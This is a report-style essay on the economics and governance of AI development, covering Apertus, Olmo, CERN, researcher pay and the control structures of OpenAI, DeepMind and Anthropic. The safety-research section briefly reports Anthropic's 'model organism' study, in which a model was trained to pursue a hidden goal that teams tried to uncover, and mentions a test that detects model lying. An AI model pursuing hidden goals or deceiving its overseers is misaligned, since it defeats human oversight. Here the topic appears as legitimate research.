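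The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and restarts, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. Electricity alone cost over a million francs, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW). Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the rule of thumb gives. Each chip therefore averaged about 30 per cent of its maximum speed, towards the upper end of the range that Denain and Wu assume. Counting failures and restarts, the average was nearer 20 per cent. Either way, a public consortium ran thousands of chips for months about as efficiently as a company might have done, which is strong evidence that academics can do at least some of the engineering.

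### How good Apertus is

The resulting model was well behind the best. The table gives average scores from Hernández-Cano and colleagues' own tests. Olmo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Llama and Qwen are open-weight models, which means people can download the models but not their training data. The figures in the first row come from applying the rule of thumb to the developers' stated token counts.

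| | Apertus 70B | Olmo 2 32B | Llama 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, 10^24 operations | 6.3 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| After pretraining: language understanding | 67.5 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| After pretraining: factual knowledge | 58.9 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Finished model: knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Finished model: coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
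| Finished model: reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 |

(The Llama column shows version 3.1 after pretraining and version 3.3 when finished.)

Llama is the most useful comparison for Apertus, because Meta trained a model of the same size on about the same number of tokens. After pretraining, the two were level on language understanding and about 8 points apart on factual knowledge. The finished Apertus model trailed Llama's by about 20 points in coding and mathematics and 22 in reasoning. Apertus did better on the tasks its builders cared most about. In a test of regional knowledge covering 44 languages, it scored 58.2 against 52.9 for Olmo 2, which had no multilingual focus.

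Independent results for Apertus are scarce. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives no current score for the 70B model in *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* because it found no public service through which to run it. Opper, a company that resells access to models, lists second-hand figures in *Apertus 8B Instruct* that are poor even for a small model. The 8B model scored 26 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions where guessing would get about 25 per cent, and zero on a hard test of computer tasks. heise online's *Apertus tested* took the team's own report as a sign that the larger model could not compete with the leaders.

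Companies that have tried Apertus report mixed results. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Swissinfo, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, September 2026). But Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation between Swiss languages, and the canton of Ticino uses it for documents too sensitive to send to a commercial service. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it for a tool that answers citizens' questions but has not yet used it for clients.

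The team released version 1.5 in July 2026. Public AI, the model's official international deployer, describes it in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) as the old model trained further, on 2 trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-parameter version and 4 trillion more for the smaller one. The new version accepts images, handles texts four times as long and can reason before it answers. Benchmark results were promised for later. Artificialy found clear improvements but told Swissinfo that other open-weight models were still better at tasks with many steps. Liip found that version 1.5 followed instructions better but still too often gave answers that its sources did not support.

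Version 1.5 did less well on openness, the project's speciality. AIAL, an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, gave the first version's training data summary an A for transparency. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* gave the new summary a C, mainly because it reported that the team had used web crawlers without explaining how.

### Why it is behind the frontier

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with everything set up, they could repeat the Apertus training run in 90 days on 4,096 chips. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models, would take more than three and a half years. It would take about 17 months on the whole of Alps with no other users. No academic team with this machine could have matched the frontier, however good its methods. But the size of the final run cannot explain why Apertus is behind Llama, or behind Olmo 2, which used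 about a fifth as much compute as Apertus.

A shortage of experiments explains some of it. The comparisons of designs and training settings detailed in the report add up to about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.2 per cent of the final run. Experiments for the separate papers and for ideas the team dropped must have used many more. But the Swiss team would have needed the whole Alps supercomputer for another seven months to match OpenAI's 2024 ratio of other research computing to final runs, which was roughly nine to one.

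Near the end of a training run, engineers reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the model usually improves quickly. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus did, but the larger one hardly changed. The team suspects that it had set the rate too low throughout, and writes in its report that the "tight schedule of the project" prevented it from testing more values at scale. The choice of a new training procedure, AdEMAMix, probably contributed too, since engineers have little experience of which settings work for it.

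Later training explains more, at least in coding and mathematics. Most of the rival models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Apertus had not. The gap between Apertus and Llama widened after pretraining, which fits this explanation. The methods were public. Meta had described its later training at length in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a successful recipe for reinforcement learning in January 2025. Secrecy may matter more at the frontier, where companies no longer publish such details. The Swiss team lacked time, people and possibly data about users. In September 2026 it took a step towards getting such data. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, has agreed to pass on feedback that users of its AI assistant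 volunteer.

The builders also had other aims. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with the EPFL professors Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, said in the version 1.5 announcement (CSCS, 2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, Jaggi gives people's trust in a model as a second measure of success, and the article reports six million downloads in a year. These aims involved trade-offs. About 40 per cent of the training text was not in English, and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that full openness rules out some data and so lowers performance.

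Still, the aims don't explain everything. The other 60 per cent of Apertus's training data was 9 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 6 trillion in Olmo 2's entire training set. The aims may also have been chosen to fit the available resources. The 2025 report referred to "world-class" models for global use and listed larger models first among its next steps. Researchers with a fixed share of one supercomputer have good reason to choose a goal they can reach. Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the Apertus community, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about how much public computing the project should get.

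### A nonprofit with permanent staff

Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, offers a partial test of how much the university setting matters. Many of its researchers also work at universities, and it publishes as much as universities do, but it has its own engineers and does not have to divide its projects into doctoral theses. It released the first Olmo model in early 2024 and has improved it repeatedly since. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 published the data, the code and intermediate copies of the models from every stage. A footnote describes the work as a team effort and lists the authors alphabetically, again by first name.

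Olmo 3 is clearly better than Apertus on standard English tests. The developers of EuroLLM, another European public project, ran both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 scored 80.1 per cent and Apertus scored 67.9, though Apertus has more than twice as many parameters and used about six times the pretraining compute. Olmo was trained with reinforcement learning, which the first Apertus was not, and Ai2 had two earlier generations to learn from. A university could add reinforcement learning quickly, but to build up similar experience it would have to keep its staff from one model to the next.

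Ai2 has not reached the frontier either. Stanford HAI reports that on several benchmarks Olmo 3.1 did about as well as Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025 with nearly 90 times as many parameters. This is weak evidence that the two are equally capable overall, because a small model with good later training can do well on school-style problems while containing much less knowledge. Stanford HAI also credits the result to careful selection of data "alone", although Ettinger and colleagues list three kinds of later training data for the model, including a set for reinforcement learning. Still, Olmo shows that a modest institution without tenure committees or thesis deadlines can train a capable model with little compute.

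### What CERN shows

Particle physics is the best evidence that huge engineering projects are possible under academic rewards. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, each have about 3,000 scientific authors. Universities and institutes in dozens of countries designed and built the detectors' parts, some as tall as a house, and physicists assembled them underground. In 2015 the two groups published a joint paper measuring the Higgs boson's mass. It had 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages.

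Physicists changed how they assign credit to make large collaborations possible. On ATLAS, newcomers must do about 80 days of technical work, such as calibrating an instrument or maintaining software, before their names can appear on papers. After that, they are listed on nearly all of them, in alphabetical order. Since hiring committees can learn almost nothing from the author list about who did what, they rely on references, internal documents and the talks a candidate was chosen to give for the collaboration. Doctoral students typically combine a technical task with an analysis that becomes their thesis. Universities could adopt all of this for AI. Apertus already has a small version of it, with alphabetical author lists and side papers.

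CERN is less encouraging about engineers. CERN's own staff built the collider, and most of them are engineers, technicians and administrators rather than research physicists. Member governments pay for them under a treaty, year after year. So universities contributed a great deal, but they relied on a permanent laboratory with its own staff and budget. CSCS played that part for Apertus on a much smaller scale. (Proposals for a "CERN for AI" usually have the laboratory in mind rather than the authorship rules.)

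The biggest difference between CERN and a public AI project such as Apertus is competition for staff. Physicists who leave for finance or software have to give up particle physics, because no company runs a collider. An engineer who leaves Apertus for Google or OpenAI can keep doing the same work, with far more chips and for several times the pay. CERN's last serious rival in the search for the Higgs boson, the Tevatron near Chicago, was also a public machine whose staff earned public salaries, and it closed in 2011.

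AI research also moves faster than particle physics. CERN's governing council approved the collider in 1994, the machine first ran in 2008, and CERN plans to use it until about 2041. A detector designed in the 1990s was still suited to finding the Higgs boson in 2012. BLOOM's plan was out of date within a month of the project's start. A two-year delay makes a model much less valuable, but it would not have made the Higgs discovery less important.

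Ageing hardware is a weaker objection, because public science can cope with hardware that ages quickly if funding is regular. Nvidia was shipping faster chips than those in Alps before the first Apertus was finished, whereas the collider's magnets have lasted for decades. But the collider's experiments also depend on ordinary computers at about 170 centres in some 40 countries, and those centres have replaced worn-out processors and disks every few years for two decades. Matching the amount that companies spend is harder.

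### The argument over pay

In a *Nature* essay, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that universities should not try to match the companies' offers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. At $2 per chip-hour, that would more than pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. Sanders and Schneier think such offers rest on a myth of the lone genius. They note that papers by larger teams tend to have more impact and that the discovery of gravitational waves took a global collaboration. They would raise the pay of doctoral students and junior researchers, restrain the growth of professors' top salaries and give credit towards tenure for public goods such as open-source software.

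The last proposal would help a project like Apertus directly, because maintaining training code would then count towards a career. Better pay for junior people would help too, since they did much of the work. It might also keep some of those most likely to leave. Sanders and Schneier cite a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. (The comparison is between two extremes, so it says little about how many people leave.)

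Their case that other rewards can make up for money is weaker. They report that researchers in industry accept salaries about 20 per cent lower if the employer lets them publish. But among the top 1 per cent of earners, the pay gap between universities and companies was about 80 per cent in 2019. Most engineers face a smaller gap, and some will accept it to do open work, as the people at Ai2 and on Apertus presumably have. It seems unlikely that enough would do so to staff a frontier laboratory.

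Sanders and Schneier do not want universities to run a frontier AI project. They praise Apertus for its "more modest and sustainable goal", which fair pay and sensible rules for assigning credit may well be enough to support. Klyman and colleagues want public institutions on the scale of Los Alamos. Those institutions would have to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies. Even Sanders and Schneier's examples of strong scientific institutions include Google DeepMind, which they cite for its work on protein structure and which pays company salaries.

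## Companies: what they reward, and the nonprofit labs that came to depend on investors

Economists have a standard explanation for why companies pay for some research and neglect the rest. Richard Nelson set it out in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow developed it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A company that pays for a discovery rarely keeps all its value, because customers usually pay less for a product than it is worth to them, and rivals copy whatever they can. Economists call the share that the company keeps the "appropriability" of the research.

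### When research pays

Suppose a project costs a company C and is worth V to society, counting the company's own earnings. Let a be the share of V that the company captures. Society gains if V > C, but the company gains only if aV > C. A company that looks only at profit will therefore turn down a project for which V > C > aV, even though society would gain from it.

The table applies this to AI research, with invented figures in millions of dollars. Each project costs 100 and would be worth 500 to society if everyone could use the result.

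| | V | a | aV | Company's choice | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold as a product | 500 | 40% | 200 | Pays for it | 400 |
| Safety result that any rival can copy | 500 | 5% | 25 | Declines | 0 |
| Training method, published | 500 | 10% | 50 | Declines | 0 |
| The same method, kept secret | 200 | 75% | 150 | Pays for it | 100 |

The company charges for access to the product model, so it collects much of the model's value in fees. The safety result might be a test that detects when a model is lying. Once rivals know how the test works, it protects their customers too and gives the company that paid for it no advantage. A government that wanted the test would have to contribute a little more than C − aV, here $75 million, and society would have a net gain of $400 million.

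Developing a training method is worth the money to a company only if it can keep the method secret. Rivals then have to rediscover it or do without it, so society gets less from the same research. Arrow saw this as a general dilemma: knowledge costs almost nothing to reuse, so people benefit most when it is free to all, but then nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. Selling the secret is also difficult, because a buyer cannot judge its value without seeing it and has no reason to pay after seeing it.

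In practice a, the share of an innovation's value that a company captures, may be very small. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948. At that rate, a project's value to society has to be more than 45 times its cost before a company will pay for it. Cheap research with a huge payoff can still meet that threshold. The transformer cost Google little by today's standards, and Google has used it in search and translation even though OpenAI built a business on it. But as experiments become more expensive, a company needs to keep a larger share of the value, which is probably one reason companies became more secretive after 2020.

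The inequality leaves out harm to people who neither build nor buy the model. If the product model did $450 million of such harm, its net value to society would be $50 million, less than it cost. The company would still build it, because it would collect $200 million. Some of that revenue might also come from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival for something nearly as good, which benefits the company much more than society. So the theory predicts that companies will do too little of the safety work that everyone can share and, quite possibly, race too much to build products.

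### Who pays for frontier models now

Companies now build and sell general-purpose models, though in 2018 a reader of Nelson might have expected them to leave that work to public laboratories, since anyone could read the transformer paper and nobody had much of a product to sell. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) puts its revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.24 billion, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier.

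Xinhua also reports a net loss of $104 billion over those nine months, but most of it was an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that would turn into shares, and as the shares rose in value it had to record a loss on the notes. Mowshowitz points out that cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. In the third quarter the company had an operating loss of $567 million, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), which is close to breaking even on revenue of about $17 billion.

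Anthropic's customers do not yet pay for its planned expansion. In November the company sold shares in a Nasdaq listing and sold more privately to seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic 2026). The two sales raised $119.5 billion, nearly $2 billion of it for existing shareholders. Zinner (2026) estimates in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company kept about $117 billion after fees, roughly thirteen times the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation.

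Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, based on the company's share-sale filing, and Zinner puts all its commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue would be about $67 billion, so revenue would have to keep growing just to cover these commitments, before the company paid its staff. A frontier company can therefore earn enough to run its present models and still depend on investors for the next ones. A ministry considering a rival project would face the same bills without revenue from customers to help pay them.

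### What companies hold back

The claim that companies neglect certain kinds of work is harder to test than the claim that they will not build models. The clearest numbers are on disclosure. By Stanford HAI's count, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about matters such as training data, computing, risks and use. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition.

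The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies for the 2025 edition, so part of the fall may come from those changes. The differences between companies within that edition are more informative. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. IBM does not compete at the frontier, and it sells models to banks and other large firms that want to know what they are buying. Disclosure probably helps IBM win customers, whereas it would mostly help the other three companies' rivals.

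Companies also have reasons for secrecy that Nelson and Arrow did not consider. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety. Describing training data can attract copyright lawsuits. Publishing some results, such as ways of getting a model to help design a weapon, could do more harm than good. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason led a company to withhold something, so the index measures secrecy much better than it measures the resulting loss to society.

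The best argument for the companies is their open-weight releases. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have let people download models that cost millions of dollars to train, and in 2025 OpenAI released two of its own. These releases can also suit a company's own interests. Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that he wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. A company that doesn't sell access loses little by giving a model away and may gain engineers and goodwill. But it will keep doing so only while it serves the company's interests. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Outsiders also cannot fully check how a company made an open-weight model without the training code and data, which companies usually keep private.

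### Narrower research topics

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos compared the topics of AI papers from companies and universities in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020). They found that the variety of topics in the field had stopped growing in the preceding years, and that papers with company authors covered a narrower range than purely academic ones. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power. They wrote less about other methods, the social effects of AI and its uses in fields such as health.

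This fits the theory, since companies have the data and the chips and can sell the results. The narrowing may still have been right, because deep learning went on to work better than nearly everyone expected, and a field that had spread its effort more evenly might have progressed more slowly. But deep learning needed researchers like Hinton, who could work on it before it made money. If companies employ most of the researchers and prefer the method that already works, fewer people will work on its eventual replacement. The study measured papers published before ChatGPT, and companies now publish less, so their private research could be broader or narrower than it was.

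### Safety work under competition

Some safety research makes money because customers notice the difference, so companies have every reason to pay for it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They presented it as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later applied it to language models and found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The same technique made ChatGPT usable.

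In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 and considered what incentive the companies had to pursue each approach. Three approaches had few or no papers and little prospect of a commercial reward: studying the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, designing systems to be safe from the start, and building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. Companies have since taken up model organisms anyway. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, challenged several teams to discover it, and published the results. Companies evidently do some safety research even when they can capture little of its benefit, at least if their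 staff care about it.

However, staff who care about safety can lose the argument. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was to spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and former colleagues told Fortune that the team never got the promised computing power. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes gave testers only days to check a model for dangerous abilities, when it had once given them months. That month OpenAI also revised its safety policy to allow weaker safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and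 judge that the overall risk would not rise much.

These cases come mostly from one company, and people who quit in protest are not neutral witnesses. But the policy revision is OpenAI's own document, and it makes the company's safeguards depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

Courts and customers push the other way. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) mentions several lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths. After the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company introduced parental controls within about a month. Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it does to others, which the simple inequality leaves out. It works best when a victim can point to a particular product and injury, and worst for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a disaster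 costing $10 trillion has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but for the owners of a company worth $1 trillion it is at most $1 billion.

### OpenAI: a board that could fire the chief executive

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others who worried about these incentives founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly so that its researchers would not have to earn a financial return for anyone. Donors pledged $1 billion but, by OpenAI's account, gave about $130 million. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start helping any careful, like-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first, but it has not done so.

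In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, because it could not raise enough in donations to pay for computing. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. The cap did little to change day-to-day incentives, because someone who invested $10 million would share in every extra dollar of profit until they had received $1 billion. Until then, the company had as much reason to please investors as any other company.

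In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors, who had no duty to investors, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Gioino reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Many employees admired Altman and thought the board had explained itself badly. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without him. The investors had no votes on the board, but Microsoft could offer jobs and chips to the entire staff.

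Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare this with a dispute over ice cream, in a paper that Gioino summarises. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever holdings. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors failed in the same way, because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers who worried most about safety left.

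That judgement depends on what OpenAI would have done if the directors had left Altman alone, which nobody knows. Fried and Reiter also have only three examples, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Foundations have controlled large Danish companies for decades without such a collapse. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk. But it also owns more than a quarter of the shares, and one of its purposes is to give the business a stable owner, so it seldom has cause to fight the other shareholders. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had power over investors but no comparable stake in the company. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, each went on to found an AI company without giving outside guardians power over its investors.

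OpenAI's current structure is a little closer to the Danish one. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control. OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety grounds.

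On paper, the Foundation can overrule every investor. Fried told Gioino that its directors are almost as free to act as their predecessors were in 2023, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. Altman chose the current board, and almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's. The Foundation now grows richer as the share price rises, which gives it more to spend on charity but also another reason to avoid an expensive confrontation. There is no public record of the committee blocking a release.

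Musk, who had given money to the original nonprofit, sued over its change of direction. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claim for $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the new structure in place and the attorneys general as the main outsiders who can hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. Fried would not be surprised if the company went back to them for looser terms before selling shares to the public.

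### DeepMind: independence by negotiation

DeepMind's founders tried to get similar protection inside a large company. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for weapons, along with an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the board members' names. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

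DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and made the combined laboratory responsible for Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. Two years later Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. No trustee or charity can overrule Alphabet's investors on DeepMind's behalf. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can outvote the other investors because their special shares carry just over half the votes, but they have no duty to use those votes for the public's benefit.

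Founder control at Google and its very profitable search business gave DeepMind years to work on problems with no quick return. In 2021 DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and it later gave away predictions for about 200 million of them. By then Alphabet had also set up a company, Isomorphic Labs, to design drugs with the same technology. As the technology became easier to profit from, DeepMind shared less. When it described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code, and it released the code for academic use six months later only after many scientists had complained.

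### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and no votes for investors

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, set up their company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, states its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Directors have to balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects. But this legal form allows directors to put the public first without requiring them to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form does not make directors answerable to anyone except shareholders.

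The company therefore gave a special share to a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The trust could elect one of five directors at first, and later two and then three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect four of seven. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four serving in October 2026: the security analyst Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. A fifth place was vacant.

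The trust's majority has been weaker in practice than on paper. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still empty in October. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they pick.

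Before the share sale, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company had not published the exact threshold or the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats this as a serious weakness, because the people the trust was meant to restrain could remove the restraint. Fried approves of the provision. He told Gioino that it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know investors can dismiss them will push for their mission without going too far. Both views are plausible, but they assume different jobs for the trustees. The trustees Fried describes could win a delay or some extra testing. They probably could not make the company give up a very profitable model they thought dangerous, which is the sort of decision Anthropic says it created the trust to make.

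The share sale moved much of this power from investors to the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change beforehand. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders now has one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything except the trust's seats. If no majority of the founders agrees, that share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they would generally be unable to affect any vote.

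Large investors have even less say. Zinner gives Amazon's stake as 14.6 per cent and Google's as 13.4 per cent, all in shares without general voting rights. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree with them. Requiring the employees' agreement is an odd safeguard, since employees with valuable shares defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them. At the offer price of $83, a founder who kept the promise would still have about $4 billion in shares.

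So the founders can overrule investors in a general vote, and the trust can do so through the board. Apart from choosing directors, neither is publicly known to have used that power against investors' wishes. This is weak evidence either way, because investors who expect to lose may never start a fight. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds partly support that view.

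Suppliers have influence that does not depend on votes. Zinner describes contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which chip deliveries trigger further payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Google is Anthropic's shareholder, chip supplier, financier and competitor. There is no sign that any supplier has used these contracts to influence safety decisions, but a company with $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year would find it expensive to withhold a product for long.

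Rivals also limit Anthropic's choices. Its founders arranged the votes so that no shareholder can force them to race, but they still expect to have to. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, yet Mowshowitz reads the filing as a refusal to do most of this alone. By his account, the company plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to competitors if that fails.

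## A single large government project: designs, size and arguments

Companies race partly because each expects its rivals to. A single government project would remove that reason within one country by pooling the money, chips and staff for frontier models in one programme. People often call this a Manhattan Project for AI, after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but they use the name for very different designs.

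### Who owns, who employs and who commands

In the original Manhattan Project, the US government owned the bombs and the plants that made material for them, but most of the staff worked for contractors. The University of California held the contract to run the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford. Leslie Groves, an army general, commanded the whole programme. A government could similarly leave AI researchers on company payrolls and still decide what they build.

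| Design | Owner of the models | Employer of the staff | Who commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The state | A government laboratory or nationalised company | Officials |
| State-led merger | Unsettled, but the state keeps military uses | The merged companies or a joint venture | National security officials |
| Programme proposed to Congress in 2024 | Unspecified | Mainly companies under federal contract | Unspecified |
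| Apollo model | Unspecified | Companies, universities and agencies | Civilian officials |
| Operation Warp Speed model | Mostly companies | Mostly companies | Companies, working to the state's targets |
| Allied partnership | Governments and companies share rights | Mainly contractors | The United States, in consultation with allies |
| CERN for AI | Member states | A joint laboratory | A council of member states |

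Full state ownership could mean a government laboratory that builds its own models or a company the state takes over. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks nationalisation very unlikely in the United States. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, taking them for less would provoke fierce legal and political opposition, and the federal government has had little practice running such companies for decades.

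In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, through contracts or a joint venture, and could return to selling civilian products after the dangerous period. Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option.

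The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, made a similar proposal that November. According to MeriTalk, the first of the 32 recommendations in its 2024 report was to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement.

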